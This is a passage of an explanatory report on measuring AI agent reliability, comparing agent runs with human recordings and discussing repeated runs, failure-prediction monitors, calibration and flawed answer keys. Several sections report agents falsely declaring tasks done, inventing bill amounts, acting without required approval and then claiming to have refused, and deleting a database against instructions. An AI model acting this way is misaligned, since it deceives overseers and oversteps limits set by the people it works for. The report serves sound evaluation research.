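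| Unfinished, but declares success | Reports sending an email that is still in drafts | How often people hand in unfinished work | Share of claimed completions that fail the outcome check |
| Impossible, but continues or invents a result | Supplies an amount for a blank scan | What people do with the same blank scan | Share of impossible tasks reported as impossible, and of possible tasks wrongly reported so |
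| Finished, but goes on | Renames the scans after mailing the total | Tidying up and extra work by people | Steps after the result first passes, and any damage they do |

Runs that end because the agent reached its step limit belong in a separate group, since the agent made no decision to stop.

In the A11y-CUA comparison, 96.7% of the default agent's runs on the 30 tasks analysed ended with the same final goal as most people's, so it usually seemed to stop in the right place. But it completed only 78.3% of the full set of 60 tasks, and it sometimes left out the final confirming click. Comparing where agents and people stop is therefore a useful first check, but it can't replace checking the outcome.

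Agents sometimes declare success on tasks they haven't finished. Xue and colleagues found agents that filled in a form and never clicked "Submit", and others that stopped early when something interrupted them. Agents' closing messages often described things that had not happened. An older automatic grader relied on those messages, so it passed many failed runs. With GPT-4o as the judge, the older grader agreed with human graders 73.9% of the time, compared with 83.6% for a new grader that ignored the closing message and looked at selected screenshots. The new grader differed in other ways too, but leaving out the agent's own account is a sensible precaution.

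**Some agents continue or invent a result when they can't do the task.** The clearest example is the agent that made up amounts for bills it couldn't read. People read the same bills without trouble, but the agent couldn't do so the way it was working. It should have stopped and reported the problem.

Some benchmarks, including WebArena, contain tasks that are impossible by design. An agent that declares every task impossible would get all of these right, so a score on them alone can be misleading. A fairer test pairs each impossible task with a nearly identical possible one. For example, one folder could hold twelve legible receipts, and another the same receipts with one scan blank. The agent should mail a total for the first and report the blank scan for the second. People should do both versions too, because some may also guess the missing amount or leave the receipt out without mentioning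 it.

People often do more than a task requires. In Wang and colleagues' study, freelancers offered several logos when the client had asked for one and took care over fonts and colours, which a client may welcome. Operator tends to recheck the task's requirements, which also adds steps after the work is done but sometimes led it to repair a missing filter. However, a late step can spoil a correct result. If the agent emails the right total and then tidies the spreadsheet by deleting a row that looks like a duplicate, the saved file no longer matches the email.

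### Settling too early

An agent can also stop considering alternatives long before it stops working. In the receipts task, it might decide at the first receipt that "amount" means the price before tax and apply that meaning to all twelve. The total would then be wrong even though every later step was orderly.

Mehta and Datta (2026), in *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, call this premature commitment and looked for signs of it inside the model. They had Llama-3.1-70B answer 100 questions from HotpotQA, a benchmark that requires looking up facts, ten times each. At every step they recorded the model's hidden state, which is the long list of numbers it computes internally before producing its next word. For each question they then measured how similar these states were across the $n$ runs:

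$$\text{similarity}=\binom{n}{2}^{-1}\sum_{i<j}\cos(\mathbf{h}_i,\mathbf{h}_j)$$

where $\mathbf{h}_i$ is the hidden state in run $i$ and the cosine is 1 when two states point in the same direction. High similarity at the fourth step went with less variation in the length of the finished runs, with a correlation of −0.35. Similar internal states early on were therefore a sign that the agent would behave in much the same way each time.

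Similarity did not distinguish an agent that had settled on a wrong answer from one that had settled on a right answer. Mehta and Datta compared 62 questions that the agent usually answered correctly with 21 that it usually got wrong while mostly giving the same answer. Average similarity was 0.903 for the first group and 0.932 for the second, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Some of those 21 questions may have been marked wrong despite acceptable answers. In a later experiment on 100 HotpotQA questions, with a more lenient rule for matching answers, the same agent scored 92.3%. That is hard to reconcile with the first analysis, in which it failed 23 of 100 questions in all ten runs. The first analysis's stricter marking probably rejected some acceptable answers, which would make the comparison between the groups less informative.

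Retrieval also explains much of the link between similar hidden states and similar behaviour, because runs that retrieved the same documents tended to behave alike. The overlap in retrieved documents predicted variation better than the hidden states did, with a correlation of −0.63, and once Mehta and Datta controlled for this overlap, the hidden states added almost nothing. On hard questions, there was no link between similar states and similar behaviour.

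The researchers also told the agent to commit to a strategy at the third step. Its runs varied 28% less than when it received neutral text of the same length, but the difference from the ordinary agent was not statistically significant. Accuracy was 90.8% with the instruction and 92.3% without it.

People also stick to first impressions. Mehta and Datta did not test people, so their study doesn't show that agents settle too early more often than people do.

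### Why people's stopping points are an imperfect standard

ARC Prize's human data show how much a study's conditions can affect when people stop. The foundation describes its games as 100% solvable by humans, meaning that at least two people solved each one. In its table for the 25 public games, 145 of the 342 attempts (42%) ended in a solution. In one game, only 2 of 14 players reached the end.

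The players had 90 minutes and tried about nine games each, or roughly ten minutes per game. They earned between $115 and $130 for the session, depending on which of ARC Prize's accounts is right, plus $5 for each game they solved, so a player who was stuck may have done better to move on than to persist. An abandoned attempt therefore doesn't show whether the player could have solved the game with another ten minutes.

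The baseline also excludes people who gave up, because it is the median of those who completed each level. In the game that two people finished, the slower of the two sets the standard for the last level. So when ARC Prize reports that GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human, it is comparing the model with successful players, who did better than the typical participant.

Incentives can affect when people stop working on a task. A freelancer who charges by the task has a reason to stop as soon as the client is likely to accept the work, but one who depends on good ratings has a reason to keep improving it. Tiredness can also make people less careful. Someone who has checked eleven receipts may only glance at the twelfth, so an agent that checks all twelve shouldn't get a lower score for taking longer.

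Researchers can reduce these problems by deciding what counts as finished before they record anybody, and by paying people for their time instead of by the task. They should also ask each person at the end whether they had finished, given up or run out of time, because a log that ends with the person saving the spreadsheet could mean any of the three.

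## Testing whether a difference predicts failure

An agent may check its work less often than a person, use different tools or take a longer route. Such a difference is evidence of unreliability only if the runs that show it fail more often. Comparing one agent run with one human run can't establish this, because the agent's next run may go differently.

*SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on business web software, includes an expense reimbursement task much like the receipts task. Several models attempted it three times each. Opus and Qwen had the same best score, 0.80, but Qwen scored lower on its other two runs. Doubao scored 0.10 all three times. Someone who saw only the best scores would have thought Qwen was as dependable as Opus.

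A steady average can hide a lot of this variation. *PHREEQC-MCQ-200* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use scientific simulators, found that in one setup the overall score had a standard deviation of only 5.5 percentage points between reruns, yet the answers to 59% of the questions changed between right and wrong. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) analysed 60,000 trajectories and found that a model's score on a whole benchmark varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run the researchers counted. Some variation remained even at temperature 0, the setting that makes a model's choices as predictable as possible.

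### Comparing runs of the same task

The remedy is to have the same agent repeat each task and then ask whether its less human-like runs fail more often:

1. Run the agent at least ten times on each task, and reset the computer each time so that no run finds files from the last one.
2. Mark every run with an outcome check that ignores the path.
3. Score each run's distance from the closest human reference, without looking at whether it passed.
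4. Within each task, subtract the average distance of the successful runs from that of the failed runs. Then average this difference over all tasks.

If $M$ is the set of tasks with at least one success and one failure, the result is

$$\Delta=\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{t\in M}\left(\bar d_t^{\,\text{fail}}-\bar d_t^{\,\text{success}}\right)$$

where each $\bar d_t$ is an average distance on task $t$. A positive $\Delta$ means that failed runs were further from human practice. To see whether chance could explain it, a researcher can shuffle the pass and fail marks within each task a few thousand times and count how often the shuffled data give a difference at least as large.

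The distance can be an edit distance, the number of precedence constraints a run breaks, or whether the run skipped the verification step, V. It is better to test these separately, because skipping V may predict failure even if using an unusual tool doesn't, and a combined score would hide that difference.

Two mistakes can create a false link between a difference and failure. If the outcome check fails every run without a V, skipping V predicts failure by definition. A run that crashes after typing the amounts has no V, S or M, so the failure caused its distance from the human record. Comparing all runs at the same early point, before any has ended, avoids the second problem.

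Tasks that the agent always passes or always fails add nothing to $\Delta$. For an agent that succeeds with probability $q$ on each attempt, the chance that $r$ attempts include both outcomes is

$$1-q^r-(1-q)^r$$

If an agent succeeds at a task 90% of the time, three attempts will include both a success and a failure only 27% of the time. Ten attempts will include both 65% of the time, and twenty attempts 88%. Most of the effort should therefore go into tasks that the agent sometimes fails, which a few trial runs can identify.

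### How task difficulty misleads

Pooling runs from different tasks, instead of comparing them task by task, can produce a convincing but false result. Suppose an agent processes two folders twenty times each, an easy one of printed receipts and a hard one of handwritten receipts. The researcher sorts the runs into those close to the human recordings and those far from them.

| | Near-human runs | Distant runs |
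|---|---|---|
| Easy folder | 4 of 16 failed (25%) | 1 of 4 failed (25%) |
| Hard folder | 3 of 4 failed (75%) | 12 of 16 failed (75%) |
| Both folders together | 7 of 20 failed (35%) | 13 of 20 failed (65%) |

In the bottom row, runs that are distant from human plans fail almost twice as often as close ones, but within each folder distance makes no difference to the failure rate. The handwriting made the agent try unusual methods and also made it fail, so forcing it to work more like a person would not have helped.

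Studies of failure prediction usually report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher warning score than a randomly chosen successful one, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking. If the warning score in the example has only two values, "near" and "distant", the AUROC is 0.65 for the two folders together and 0.50 within each.

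The effect can be much larger in practice. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that attempted two programming tasks ten times each. It solved one nine times and the other once. A predictor that uses only each task's known failure rate has an AUROC of 0.90 over the twenty runs. Within either task, its AUROC is 0.50, because it gives every run of a task the same score.

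With many tasks, the pooled figure says almost nothing about individual runs. It is a weighted average,

$$A_{\text{pooled}}=w\,A_{\text{within}}+(1-w)\,A_{\text{across}}$$

where $w$ is the share of failure–success pairs in which both runs come from the same agent and task. In the collections that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues studied, $w$ was below 0.0007. Replacing a predictor that guesses within each task with a perfect one would therefore raise this part of the pooled figure by less than 0.0004. A predictor that knew only the failure rates reached a pooled AUROC of up to 0.945, about as high as the best published systems for spotting failing runs.

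When the researchers compared runs of the same task, monitors that watched the early part of a run scored only 0.50 to 0.55. The signal became stronger later in the run and was clearer for weaker agents. They calculated that a monitor would need to score roughly 0.84 to 0.93 for stopping runs early to be worthwhile. Knowing that a task is hard is still useful, since an employer could give the handwritten folder to a person, but it doesn't help anyone decide whether to interrupt a run in progress.

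Longer runs can be associated with either failure or success, depending on which runs are compared. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025) found that failed programming runs were longer than successful ones, by 12.6% to 82.5% depending on the agent and benchmark. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) looked at 416 tasks that some agents solved and others didn't, and found that the agents that succeeded took more steps than those that failed on the same task.

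That result doesn't prove that long runs are good. It compares different agents on the same tasks, and the more capable agents may have been the ones that kept working. Testing whether run length predicts failure requires keeping both the task and the agent the same.

### The same agent on the same task

In *Capable but Unreliable*, Lee (2026) nearly carried out the whole procedure. Lee used data from Toolathlon, a benchmark in which 22 models each attempted 108 tasks three times, with applications such as Gmail, Notion and online shops. In 515 of the 2,286 model-task pairs, the model succeeded on some attempts and failed on others.

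For each task, Lee built a reference from the tools that more than half of the successful runs had used, leaving out runs by models from the same family as the one under test. The score for a run is the overlap between its tools $A$ and the reference tools $C$:

$$\frac{|A\cap C|}{|A\cup C|}$$

Successful runs scored 0.060 higher on average than failed runs of the same model on the same task. This difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it is small. A run that uses all eight reference tools and two extra ones scores 0.80, and a third extra tool would lower that to 0.73. The average gap is therefore equivalent to slightly less than the effect of adding one extra tool to such a run.

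Successful and failed runs were indistinguishable through the first half, and the gap between them became statistically significant only three quarters of the way through. The first tool call didn't predict the result either, since runs that began with the less common choice succeeded 51.3% of the time. But once an agent had called a tool outside the reference set, its next call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to be outside it too.

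Lee concludes that drifting from the usual tools causes failure, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that the two are linked. Comparing runs of the same model on the same task rules out differences in ability and difficulty, but an agent may call extra tools because it has already made a mistake, such as misreading a file halfway through. That would also produce a gap that appears late and grows. To test for a cause, an experiment would have to steer randomly chosen runs back to the usual tools and see whether they succeeded more often than the others, much as the substitution test does with plans.

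Lee also estimates that restarting the third of runs with the lowest overlap when they are three quarters complete would raise their success rate by 8.8 percentage points. By then, the first attempt has already used most of its compute.

The reference in this study came from successful agents, so the study doesn't show that differing from people predicts failure. Someone could repeat the analysis with tools taken from human recordings, and the result might well differ, since agents use programs for much of what people do by hand.

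Any test of whether deviations predict failure has to account for how often they occur in successful runs. *How GUI Agents Fail* (2026), which tests agents on graphical software, found at least one deviation or loop in 663 of 1,294 successful runs, or 51%. Rejecting every run with a deviation or loop would therefore discard about half of the successful ones.

### Succeeding every time

Repeated runs also give a direct measure of how often an agent can be relied on. The measure pass^k is the chance that an agent succeeds on all $k$ attempts at a task, averaged over $T$ tasks:

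$$\text{pass}^k=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}p_t^{\,k}$$

where $p_t$ is its success rate on task $t$. Agents A and B, the two imaginary agents compared earlier, both average 90%. A always fails the same tenth of the folders, so its pass^8 is 0.90. B is equally likely to fail any folder, so its pass^8 is 0.9⁸, or 0.43.

Comparing pass^k with the average success rate can therefore reveal whether failures are concentrated in certain tasks. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (Mehta, 2026) cites a result from τ-bench, the customer service simulation, in which GPT-4o had an average success rate of 60% but a pass^8 of only 25%. If every task had been equally risky, pass^8 would have been 0.6⁸, or less than 2%. The model must have been quite reliable on some tasks and almost certain to fail on others.

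A related measure, pass@k, is the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts. It suits work where someone can pick out a successful attempt. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* found gaps of up to 24.9 points between the two measures, so a report that gives only pass@k can make an agent look far more dependable than it is.

Abichandani, Chong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* that pass^k counts only passes and fails, so it gives no credit for partly correct work.

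A perfect record is also weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose an agent completes the receipts task twenty times without a failure. The highest failure rate $f$ that is still compatible with this result at 95% confidence satisfies

$$(1-f)^{20}=0.05$$

which gives about 14%. An agent that fails one folder in seven would have a run of twenty successes roughly 5% of the time.

| Runs without a failure | Failure rate could still be as high as |
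|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Dividing 3 by the number of runs gives nearly the same answer when there are more than about twenty runs. The last row corresponds to the 99.9% success rate that Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan mention for unsupervised, high-stakes work. Few evaluators could test every task that often.

These limits apply only to the conditions tested. Twenty runs on one folder of printed receipts don't show how the agent handles handwriting. Running the agent once on each of twenty different folders would cover more conditions, but a researcher couldn't tell whether a failure came from a hard folder or an unlucky run.

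### How alike an agent's runs are

Of the four dimensions of reliability, repeated runs measure consistency most directly. In the version of their paper presented at ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The models did 165 tasks from GAIA, a set of questions that require browsing and working with files, and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. The researchers left out the other 24 airline tasks because earlier work had found errors in them. Each model did every task five times, at temperature 0 where the developer allowed it.

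For outcome consistency, let $s$ be the share of a task's five runs that succeed. The task's score is

$$(2s-1)^2$$

and the agent's score is the average over all tasks. A task scores 1 if all five runs succeed or all five fail, 0.36 if the split is four to one, and 0.04 if it is three to two. An earlier version of the paper had a different formula, which Princeton's *Methodology* page for its reliability dashboard still gives. With five runs, the older formula works out at zero for any task with mixed results, so it can't tell a single failure from an even split. Anyone comparing consistency scores should check which formula produced them.

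Two further measures compare the trajectories themselves, using every pair of runs $i$ and $j$ of the same task. One ignores order and looks at how often each kind of action occurs. The other is based on edit distance:

$$C^{d}=1-\operatorname{mean}\,\text{JSD}(p_i,p_j)\qquad C^{s}=1-\operatorname{mean}\,\frac{\text{EditDist}(a_i,a_j)}{\max(|a_i|,|a_j|)}$$

Here $p_i$ lists the share of each kind of action in run $i$, and $a_i$ is its sequence of actions. JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how much two lists of shares differ. It is 0 when they are identical and 1 when the runs have no kind of action in common. If one run of the receipts task follows the order O-R-T-V-S-M and another follows O-R-T-S-V-M, the pair scores 1 on $C^d$ because the runs contain the same actions, but only 0.67 on $C^s$ because V and S are swapped.

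Across repeated runs, every model was more consistent in the kinds of action it took than in their order, a pattern that Rabanser and colleagues call "what but not when". The current figures on Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA show this pattern. Across 15 agents, consistency scores range from 0.71 to 0.90 for the mix of actions and from 0.53 to 0.79 for their sequence. GPT-5.5 has the lowest score on both, although it answers 62.8% of the questions correctly. Princeton's *Agent* page for the model lists its overall consistency as 0.61 on GAIA but 0.84 on the dashboard's other benchmark, so its consistency depends a good deal on the kind of task.

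Part of the gap between the two scores comes from how they are calculated. If one run reads and types once (R-T) and another does so twice (R-T-R-T), the shares of each action are the same, so $C^d$ is 1. But $C^s$ is 0.5, even though both runs follow the same order. A low sequence score can therefore reflect a difference in length, and the figures don't show how much of the variation comes from order.

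Raj, Krishna and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency as a Testable Property*, offer a way to compare two groups of runs while allowing for the variation within each. They used it to compare an agent's ordinary runs with its runs on reworded or altered tasks, but it would work equally well for agents and people. With $k$ as a similarity score between two trajectories, the squared distance between group $P$ and group $Q$ is

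$$\mathbb{E}[k(P,P')]+\mathbb{E}[k(Q,Q')]-2\,\mathbb{E}[k(P,Q)]$$

The first two terms are the average similarity within each group, and the last is twice the average similarity between them. The result is near zero if the agent's plans resemble human plans as closely as plans within each group resemble one another. Calculating it once with a similarity score that ignores the order of steps and again with one that accounts for it shows whether the groups differ in which steps they include or in how they order them.

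Princeton's trajectory scores can't show whether a difference predicts failure, because the dashboard compares only successful runs. They reflect how many different ways an agent can succeed. Rabanser and colleagues found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, and suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a task. If so, low trajectory consistency may sometimes be a sign of ability.

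### What agreement between runs predicts

Mehta tested whether disagreement between a model's runs on the same question predicts wrong answers. Four models each answered 200 HotpotQA questions ten times, for 8,000 runs in total, using tools to search, retrieve a document and submit an answer. Models were right 82 to 87% of the time on questions where their ten runs followed at most two different sequences of actions, compared with 41 to 65% where the runs followed four or more.

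The table gives the AUROC for predicting that a model's most common answer was wrong. The columns come from different subsets of the questions, so small differences between them mean little.

| Model | Agreement at step 2 | Best signal from complete runs | Model's stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.58 | 0.78 | Not tested |
| GPT-5 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
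| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.49 | 0.71 | 0.48 |

Agreement on the second action predicted failure hardly better than guessing, but measures of complete runs predicted it better. For three of the models, the best signal was how widely the final answers varied, while for Gemini it was the number of different action sequences. Mehta reports whichever signal worked best for each model on these questions, so the figures would probably be somewhat lower on new questions.

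Difficulty also explains part of this result, because runs on hard questions are more likely both to disagree and to fail. After Mehta controlled for difficulty, the correlation between the number of action sequences and accuracy was −0.49 for Gemini, −0.16 for GPT-5 and Llama, and practically zero for Claude. The remaining link is weak for GPT-5 and Llama, while Claude was right so often that there was little variation in accuracy to explain.

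Agreement also describes a set of runs on the same question rather than any single run. If seven runs of the receipts task give one total and three give another, the disagreement is a reason to check the folder, but it can't show which total is right.

Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, ran six models ten times each on 19 tasks with simulated email, calendar and contact tools. When two runs diverged, they did so within the first two tool calls 60% of the time. Yagubyan recommends comparing a run's first two calls with a reference and flagging the run if they differ.

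The recommendation goes further than the evidence. Even the hard tasks took only three tool calls on average, so the first two calls were most of the run. We also can't predict which of two runs will fail just from where they split. An early departure seems to be a poor predictor of failure, given Mehta's step-2 results, the lack of any gap in the first half of Lee's runs, and the weak early monitors that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues tested.

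Yagubyan compared whole runs and found that 90.2% were correct where a model's tool sequences were most alike, and 61.2% where they were least alike. But this comparison mixes tasks of different difficulty. Some requests were deliberately vague, such as "Help me prepare for my meetings tomorrow", and those also produced the most varied sequences.

The inputs to the tools varied more than the choice of tools, but Yagubyan found no significant link between variation in inputs and correctness. This is plausible for the study's tasks, where one run might search for "budget" and another for "budget report". It wouldn't hold for the receipts task, where a difference in input can be an error, such as typing 84 instead of 48.

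### Consistently wrong

Consistent runs can all be wrong, for example if an agent takes the pre-tax price from every receipt. The cause of this kind of error is in the model, the instructions or the tools, which stay the same from one run to the next.

In Lee's data, all three runs had the same result for 1,771 combinations of model and task, and in 1,485 of these (84%) every run failed. The best model succeeded only 38.6% of the time, and current models would no doubt do better, but the proportion shows that consistency means little unless you also check the outcomes. On Princeton's GAIA page, the least accurate agent gets 12.9% of the questions right and has an outcome consistency of 0.84, the same as an agent that gets 79.2% right.

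In Mehta's study, 5.5 to 10% of questions, depending on the model, had consistent runs but a wrong answer. On the hardest questions, 52 of the 61 cases of consistent behaviour were marked wrong. About 30% of those were acceptable answers that the marking rule rejected, for instance because they used "and" instead of "&", but the rest were real errors.

Such errors limit how much repeated runs can help. Taking the most common answer of three runs raised accuracy by at most 2 points. Accepting an answer only when all three runs agreed worked better for Claude, GPT-5 and Llama. Their accuracy rose to between 87 and 88%, but they answered only 54 to 62% of the questions. Gemini's accuracy rose only from 72.2% to 73.4%. An employer who tries this with receipts would still need someone to check a sample of the folders on which every run agreed.

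### Stated confidence

An agent's own confidence is another possible warning sign, and it needs only one run. Researchers usually ask the agent to rate its confidence after it has finished. To measure calibration, they sort the results into groups by stated confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy:

$$P_{\text{cal}}=1-\sum_{b}\frac{n_b}{N}\left|\bar y_b-\bar c_b\right|$$

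where group $b$ contains $n_b$ of the $N$ results, $\bar y_b$ is the share of them that are right and $\bar c_b$ is their average confidence. Suppose an agent reports 90% confidence for 60 folders and gets 48 of them right, then reports 60% for another 40 and gets 24 right. The first group is 10 points overconfident and the second is exactly right, so the score is 1 − 0.6 × 0.1, or 0.94.

Rabanser and colleagues found that calibration improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination, the ability to give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones, generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA. On Princeton's GAIA page, the most accurate agent has a calibration score of 0.79 but a discrimination score (AUROC) of only 0.57, so its confidence helps little in choosing which answers to recheck. The least accurate agent is very overconfident, with a calibration score of 0.38, but has a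 higher AUROC of 0.73.

These AUROC figures come from comparing different questions, so they partly measure whether an agent can tell which questions are hard. An employer needs that information when deciding which folders to recheck, but it isn't evidence that the agent would notice a mistake on an easy folder.

In Mehta's study, agreement between runs predicted whether an answer was right better than stated confidence did. On the same 100 questions, agreement had an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.74, compared with 0.48 to 0.55 for confidence, and combining them brought no improvement. But measuring agreement takes several runs, and the share of runs that agreed differed from the actual accuracy by 9 to 17 points on average, so nine matching totals out of ten don't mean a 90% chance that the total is right.

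## Judging reliability on real tasks

A laboratory comparison supports conclusions about the tasks, screens and answer keys it used. Real work differs from all three, and the differences can make an agent look better or worse than it is.

### Recorded screens and live websites

An easy way to compare an agent with a person is to show the agent the screens from a human recording, one at a time. The agent proposes an action for each screen, and software compares it with what the person did. The test then moves on to the person's next screen, whatever the agent proposed. Researchers first tested agents on Mind2Web this way.

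An agent tested like this never sees the results of its own mistakes. If it proposes typing 84 instead of 48 in the receipts task, the next screen still shows the 48 that the person typed. When the agent reaches V, the total on the screen is correct, so the test can't show whether the agent would have noticed its error.

Mistakes also add up differently in live work. Suppose an agent goes wrong on 1% of recorded screens, and that after a live mistake every later step is wrong too. With $\varepsilon$ as the error rate and $T$ as the number of steps, the expected number of wrong steps is

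$$\varepsilon T \ \text{ on recorded screens, and up to } \ \varepsilon\,\frac{T(T+1)}{2} \ \text{ live}$$

That works out to 0.28 wrong steps on recorded screens, and up to about 4 live, for the 28-step version of the receipts task. An agent that notices and repairs its mistakes will do better, but recorded screens don't test that ability.

Recorded screens can also make an agent look worse than it is, because a recording contains only one route and any other counts as an error. In *GPT-4V(ision) is a Generalist Web Agent, if Grounded*, Zheng, Gou and colleagues (2024) measured success on both recorded screens and live websites for 90 Mind2Web tasks, after updating or replacing those that no longer worked. The models are now old, but the comparison is still useful. SeeAct is the researchers' own agent.

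| Agent | Recorded, no errors allowed | Recorded, one error allowed | Live |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAN-T5-XL, trained on Mind2Web | 4.4% | 24.4% | 8.9% |
| GPT-4, text only | 1.1% | 12.2% | 13.3% |
| SeeAct with GPT-4V | 3.3% | 12.2% | 37.8% |
| SeeAct, with a person carrying out its intended actions | 13.3% | 27.8% | 51.1% |

SeeAct with GPT-4V completed 3 of 90 tasks when every step had to match a recorded human plan, and 34 when it was run on live websites. Zheng and colleagues attribute the gap to tasks having several workable plans.

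The ranking also changed between recorded screens and live sites. With one error allowed, FLAN-T5-XL scored twice as high as SeeAct with GPT-4V on recorded screens, but SeeAct succeeded four times as often on live sites. FLAN-T5-XL had probably learned to choose what Mind2Web's annotators chose, which helps less on pages they never opened. Even the live tests didn't measure unattended work, because a person checked that each action was safe before it ran.

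Online-Mind2Web has only live scores, so it can't provide a second measurement of this gap, but it does show that two live tests can disagree widely. Developers had reported success rates of about 90% on WebVoyager, an earlier live benchmark, whereas the best agent that Xue and colleagues tested on Online-Mind2Web reached 61.3%. This is partly because WebVoyager's tasks were easier. A simple program that ran one Google search and opened a result solved 51% of a sample of WebVoyager tasks, but only 22% of a sample from Online-Mind2Web. A live test therefore also needs tasks as hard as those in the real job.

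### The parallel with automated driving

Driving researchers have studied the same problem more closely. They can score a program by how well it predicts a human driver's recorded steering or path, or let it drive in a simulator. In 2018, Felipe Codevilla and colleagues compared the two methods in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* and found that two programs with the same prediction error could differ dramatically in how well they drove.

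*Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner et al., 2023) found that the program that best predicted the human path had no information about its surroundings except the centre line of its lane. It would be unsafe on the road because it couldn't detect other traffic. But predicting that people will follow their lane gives a good average score, because they usually do.

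Routine steps also dominate the average in office work. In the receipts task, 24 of the 28 steps are reading and typing. An agent that matches the person at every step except V scores 27 out of 28, or 96%.

The parallel has limits, because an office agent can usually stop and look again, while a car has to react within about a second. Recorded screens are still useful for finding which screens an agent misreads. To measure reliability, researchers need to let the agent work in a live copy of the software and see the consequences of its actions.

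### Faulty answer keys

A live test can still mark correct work as wrong. The best-documented case is τ-bench, where 24 of the 50 airline tasks contain errors such as a wrong expected answer or an ambiguous request. Rabanser and colleagues compared results with and without these 24 tasks and found that accuracy and measured calibration were both clearly higher on the sound tasks.

Correcting the answer key improves measured calibration because errors in the key make a justifiably confident agent look overconfident. Suppose an agent reports 90% confidence for each of 50 folders and gets 45 right. If the key is wrong for five of those 45, the agent's measured accuracy falls to 80% and it appears 10 points overconfident.

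Consistency and robustness did not reliably improve on the sound tasks. For consistency, one likely reason is that an agent graded against a wrong answer key can fail every run, which counts as perfect consistency.

Kirgis and colleagues audited the same 50 tasks separately and found 25 faulty. Nine had answers that conflicted with the airline's policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. Removing these tasks raised the average share that 13 agents passed on all five attempts from 20.8% to 40.0%. This implies that the agents passed only about 1.6% of the faulty tasks on all five attempts.

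Part of that rise occurred because the audit began by looking for tasks that nearly every agent failed. Removing such tasks raises the average even if nothing is wrong with them. The researchers checked every task by hand, but auditors can disagree. The two audits reached the same verdict on 41 tasks, and only 20 tasks were judged faulty by both. GPT-5, given the same job, flagged 35 tasks, including 12 that Kirgis and colleagues considered sound.

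Other benchmarks have similar faults:

- *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) describes a run on τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, in which the agent took all five expected actions and correctly reported the cost of two reservations as $708. It failed because the key required the figure 1628.
- *WorkBench Revisited* (2026) reports that ten email tasks displayed line breaks as codes, while the answer key contained real line breaks. An agent that copied the text faithfully failed all ten.
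- *ELT-Bench-Verified* (2026) examined 660 columns of data that an agent had apparently got wrong, and blamed the benchmark for 33% of them. But only 12 of the 81 failed tasks contained no mistakes by the agent.

Faulty scoring can also make an agent look better than it is. *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese version of τ-bench, found that the original scoring inflated the results of small models. Their scores fell substantially once empty and malformed outputs counted as failures.

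The simplest precaution for the receipts task is to run the outcome check on the human recordings too. If a careful person fails the check, or every agent gives the same "wrong" total, someone should add up the receipts again. Agents' failure alone isn't a reason to drop a task.

### Rare and severe failures

An agent that occasionally does serious damage will usually pass a short test. Khurdi (2026), in *No Task Fails Every Time*, ran nine models on 20 simulated business tasks, for a total of 2,128 runs, and compared the database before and after each run. In one task, the agent had to wait for a committee's approval before making a change. Claude Opus 4.6 made the change without approval in 5 of 32 runs, and Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in 1 of 16.

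The table shows how often a test would miss a failure of this kind, assuming independent runs. The last row is hypothetical.

| Share of runs with the failure | Missed by 1 run | Missed by 5 runs | Missed by 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 in 32 (gpt-oss-120b) | 63% | 10% | under 0.1% |
| 5 in 32 (Claude Opus 4.6) | 84% | 43% | 3% |
| 1 in 16 (Claude Haiku 4.5) | 94% | 72% | 28% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% |

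The rates are uncertain, especially the one based on a single failure. But Khurdi found that no combination of model and task in the main test caused damage every time, so there was no fixed list of dangerous tasks for an employer to avoid. One family of models also made the change and then reported refusing it.

Rabanser and colleagues cite two incidents from 2025 in which AI agents failed in real use. In one, according to news reports, Replit's AI coding assistant deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it. In the other, a Washington Post columnist reported that OpenAI's Operator spent $31 on a dozen eggs without getting his confirmation.

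The table shows which comparisons would probably have flagged these runs if the same failures had occurred during testing.

| Comparison | Database deletion | Egg purchase |
|---|---|---|
| Share of steps matched with a person's | No, the deletion may be one command among hundreds | Hardly, a purchase adds only a few clicks |
| Where the person and the agent stop | No | Yes, if the person stopped to ask |
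| A precedence constraint | Yes: permission before deletion | Yes: confirmation before payment |
| Check of the requested result only | Only if the result depended on the lost data | No, the agent did find eggs |
| Check of everything that changed | Yes | Yes |

If an agent copied a person's 200 steps exactly and added one command that deleted the database, its edit-distance similarity would still be 99.5%. A precedence constraint would flag the run, but only if someone had written the constraint and the deletion happened during testing. Each news report describes a single incident, so we don't know how many test runs it would have taken for the deletion to occur.

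More ordinary mistakes with money do appear in tests. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports cases where an agent refunded $200 instead of $100, and where it charged $2,010 to a customer with a $1,000 budget, using the wrong payment method. Rabanser and colleagues found that wrong charges and refunds were the most common violations in their airline tests. Repeated runs are a good way to find mistakes this frequent. For rarer and worse mistakes, it is safer to remove the agent's ability to make them, for instance by giving it a copy of the database or blocking payments until the user approves them.

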